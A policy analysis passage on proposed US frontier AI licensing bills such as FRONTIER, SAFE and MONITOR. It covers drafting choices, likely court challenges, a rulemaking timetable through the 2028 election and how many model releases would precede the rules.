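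The executive branch has asked for something similar much sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, has set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Informal pressure can get developers to hire an auditor within weeks, but it doesn't come with FRONTIER's penalties or its rules on auditors' independence.

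Under SAFE, the emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim calls that "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI progress, but it is short for federal rulemaking, only three months longer than the OCC needed to finish its stablecoin rule. If the 18 months began on July 1, 2027, they would end on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before a new president takes office.

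### Drafting choices that save time

Congress could most simply protect a licensing rule from a challenge under the major questions doctrine by writing that nobody may release a frontier model without a license from the Secretary. That wording would also make the bill harder to pass, because it would give opponents a clear target. If licensing worked badly, the agency could not replace it with strict liability or mandatory insurance.

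Express delegation protects the details, such as which models need a license. FRONTIER delegates only part of that decision, letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by rule but not lower it. That works if computing gets cheaper and harmless models exceed the threshold. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the government would have to wait for Congress, as the FDA did with synthetic nicotine. A power to move the threshold both ways would fix this, but it would also let an administration opposed to licensing exempt nearly everyone and a zealous one cover small companies.

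The July text also has a drafting error in this provision. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so the power to raise the compute threshold applies to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A court would probably correct the error, since "l" is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is the right one, but it is risky to rely on a court to fix a delegation of power.

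An interim final rule would save the most time. Congress would have to authorize it explicitly, because courts have generally held that a tight statutory deadline alone is not good cause for skipping comments. Congress gave that authorization in October 1996, when it told the Federal Aviation Administration to charge airlines that fly over the United States without landing and to set the fees by interim final rule. The agency published the fees about five months later, in March 1997. In January 1998 the D.C. Circuit upheld the use of an interim final rule but threw out the fees, because the agency had not based them on its costs as the law required. Comments might have caught that mistake before the lawsuit. FRONTIER would instead require section 553 procedure for every rule.

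Duties that bind without an agency rule protect against a slow agency. FRONTIER's one-year duties work this way, and so does the fixed starting date in the stablecoin law. But Congress has to settle the content in advance, and developers must comply with general phrases before anyone has explained them. The risk is greater for a license. If the ban began on a fixed date before the licensing office opened, it would block every new model, including safe ones. Congress could avoid that by giving temporary permission to any developer that had filed a complete application and passed a basic test.

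Congress could shorten the lawsuits by sending challenges to a licensing rule straight to the D.C. Circuit and requiring them within 60 days of the rule's publication. Going straight to that court would have cut out a 14-month district court stage in the e-cigarette case. FRONTIER names a special court for emergency orders, but the official summary mentions none for challenges to the rules. Without such a provision, a developer could sue near its headquarters, and a startup could do so years after the rule is published.

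A filing deadline disadvantages companies founded after it passes. The Clean Air Act allows a challenge after the usual 60 days if the grounds for it arose later, and an AI law could do the same. Sending all challenges to a single court also means that one panel's mistake applies nationwide until the Supreme Court corrects it.

### Challenges that Congress cannot rule out

A developer could argue that requiring a license to release a model is a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, and no statute can change that. In the closest precedent, a Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the government could not require an export license to publish encryption source code. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

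Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is protected. Even if the output is protected, the government can sometimes regulate what software does. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function.

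On that reasoning, a license for training is the safest kind from legal challenge, since training is mostly industrial activity. A ban on openly publishing model weights is the most vulnerable, because it stops someone from sharing something like a text with the public. The government could defend refusing a license because a model can help someone make a pathogen, but almost certainly not because of the political opinions in the model's answers.

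Congress can make a licensing law more likely to survive in court by adding procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law and held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt court review. FRONTIER's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these requirements, since they expire and the Secretary must justify them. A licensing law with no time limit for decisions would be much easier to challenge.

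Challengers could also claim that Congress has given away its legislative power. The Supreme Court rejected that claim 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the fees that phone companies pay to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the program, and Justice Kagan's majority opinion read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. An AI law with a comparable limit should survive this challenge. FRONTIER's test for auditors, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, probably gives enough guidance, but a law that let the Secretary refuse any license "in the Secretary's discretion" might not.

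The same decision helps bills that rely on private auditors. A private company calculates the phone fees, and challengers argued that Congress could not give it government power. The Court disagreed because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions. Under FRONTIER, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to stop it. MONITOR would be easier to challenge if its private testers' verdict were final. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research* and want a stricter test, so a cautious drafter would leave the final decision to an official.

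Poor reasoning is the agency's own fault, but a statute's wording can make a rule harder to defend. FRONTIER requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to include developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. No training compute threshold separates the two groups neatly, so a developer could always point to a safe model above the line or a dangerous one below it. A standard such as "reasonably approximates" would be easier to defend. The surest protection is to put the threshold and the main requirements in the statute itself, because courts do not review Congress's reasoning as they do an agency's, though Congress would then have to pass any updates.

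### The timetable

Suppose that a licensing law like MONITOR takes effect on July 1, 2027, names the power, lets the Secretary define key terms and requires ordinary notice and comment. The lead time from enactment is then:

**Lead time = D + R₁ + C + A + R₂ + the longer of E and L**

D is the time to draft the proposal and its economic analysis, R₁ and R₂ are the two White House reviews, C is the comment period, and A is the time to answer comments and revise. E is the waiting period between publication and the effective date. L is the time from publication until any court-ordered stay ends, or zero if no court grants one. The formula uses the longer of E and L because the lawsuit and the waiting period run at the same time.

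| Step (months) | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: drafting and analysis | 6½ | 15½ | 20½ |
| R₁: first White House review | 1 | 2½ | 4 |
| C: comments | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A: answers and revision | 4½ | 11½ | 26½ |
| R₂: second White House review | 1 | 2½ | 4 |
| E: publication to effective date | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total without a stay** | **17** | **36** | **60** |
| Proposal | mid-February 2028 | January 1, 2029 | mid-July 2029 |
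| Final rule | October 1, 2028 | May 1, 2030 | May 1, 2032 |
| **Rule binds** | **December 1, 2028** | **July 1, 2030** | **July 1, 2032** |
| L: stay, if a court grants one | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Rule binds after a stay | February 1, 2029 | May 1, 2031 | January 1, 2034 |

The fast case uses the OCC's 15 months from statute to final rule. It assumes strong White House support, a detailed statute and experienced staff, but an AI licensing office would have at most two of those.

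The middle case allows 18 months before the proposal, roughly midway between the Interior Department's median of just over a year under a narrow delegation and the two years that the cyber incident agency took. It then allows the typical 16 months from proposal to final rule. The total is a year shorter than the four years that agencies usually need when they start from scratch, because Congress would already have decided what to regulate and how.

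The slow case uses the timetable of the cyber incident rule, assuming that rule is published in mid-January 2027. A licensing rule could take even longer. The FDA took almost seven years to publish its e-cigarette rule after Congress gave it the power to do so.

The totals are more reliable than the individual rows. Agencies publish the dates of proposals and final rules, but not how long their staff spent on each task, so the breakdown within each total is an estimate.

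The stay rows assume that the government wins in an appeals court. Supreme Court review could add 9 to 18 months if the stay continued. Without a stay, even a lawsuit as long as the one over e-cigarettes would not add to the lead time.

If a court vacates the rule for poor reasoning, the agency still has its statutory authority and might need another year or two to publish a better version. If the court finds that the agency lacked authority, Congress would have to pass a new law before the agency could try again. In the middle case, a loss in May 2031 followed by two years of legislating and another 36 months of rulemaking would push the date to May 2036. Two years is probably optimistic, since Congress took more than nine to respond after the FDA lost its tobacco case.

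Authority to issue an interim final rule would shorten the timetable more than any other drafting choice. At the fast pace, the agency could publish the rule in mid-February 2028, and it would take effect by mid-April even with the full 60-day wait.

### The 2028 election

President Trump cannot run again, so a new president will take office on January 20, 2029, whichever party wins the election on November 7, 2028.

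In the fast case, the rule would become binding seven weeks before the handover, but the new Congress could still disapprove it. The Congressional Review Act gives a new Congress a fresh chance to disapprove rules issued in roughly the last 60 working days of the old one. The cutoff fell in June in 2016 and in August in 2020 and 2024, and nobody can calculate it exactly until Congress adjourns. A final rule published on October 1, 2028 would almost certainly miss it. To publish before a mid-June cutoff, the agency would have to finish within eleven and a half months of enactment, about a quarter less time than the OCC took.

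Disapproval is a real danger only if both Congress and the new president oppose the rule. It would leave the licensing statute in place, but the agency would have to write a substantially different rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission took almost four years to do that after Congress canceled its rule on oil and mining payments. If the statute banned unlicensed releases from a fixed date, developers could have no way to get a license until the new rule was in place.

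In the middle case, the agency would publish its proposal on January 1, 2029, 19 days before the administration ends. A proposal binds nobody, so the next president could withdraw it without much explanation or take no action on it. New administrations usually freeze unfinished rules for review even when they mostly agree with them, and the table includes no time for such a review. If the next president opposed licensing, the rule would move forward only if the statute set a deadline and someone was willing to sue to enforce it.

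Duties written into the statute are harder for a new president to undo. Under FRONTIER's schedule, developers would already be publishing safety frameworks by July 2028, and the president could not cancel that requirement without Congress. The Attorney General could decline to enforce it, but the July text also lets participating state attorneys general sue.

### How many models would come first?

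In 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude 4 in May, Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, or about one major model every three months. The gap was shorter in spring 2026, with the first Mythos announcement in April and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. At one release every three months, one developer would release about five models before the rule took effect in the fast case, 12 in the middle case and 20 in the slow case. Not all of these would be large advances, but the agency would be writing its tests for models that did not exist when Congress passed the law.

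Emergency powers cover part of that gap. Under SAFE or the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary could act against a particular model long before the standards were ready, but would need evidence of serious and fairly immediate danger, which officials may not have until after a release. SAFE could also narrow the gap by slowing development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities," though that power, like most of the others, would presumably have to wait 18 months.

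The mismatch would continue after the rule took effect. If the agency had 120 days to decide on each application, as stablecoin regulators do, a developer could have its next model ready before it had permission to release the last one. Congress could shorten the review, but the tests would be less thorough. It could instead have the agency license the developer and review its safety practices at regular intervals, with separate approval only for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. FRONTIER's audits work partly this way, since a licensed auditor assesses the company's practices and reports at least every six months. This kind of license would keep pace with releases more easily, but the government would have to trust a company's procedures for models that no official had tested.
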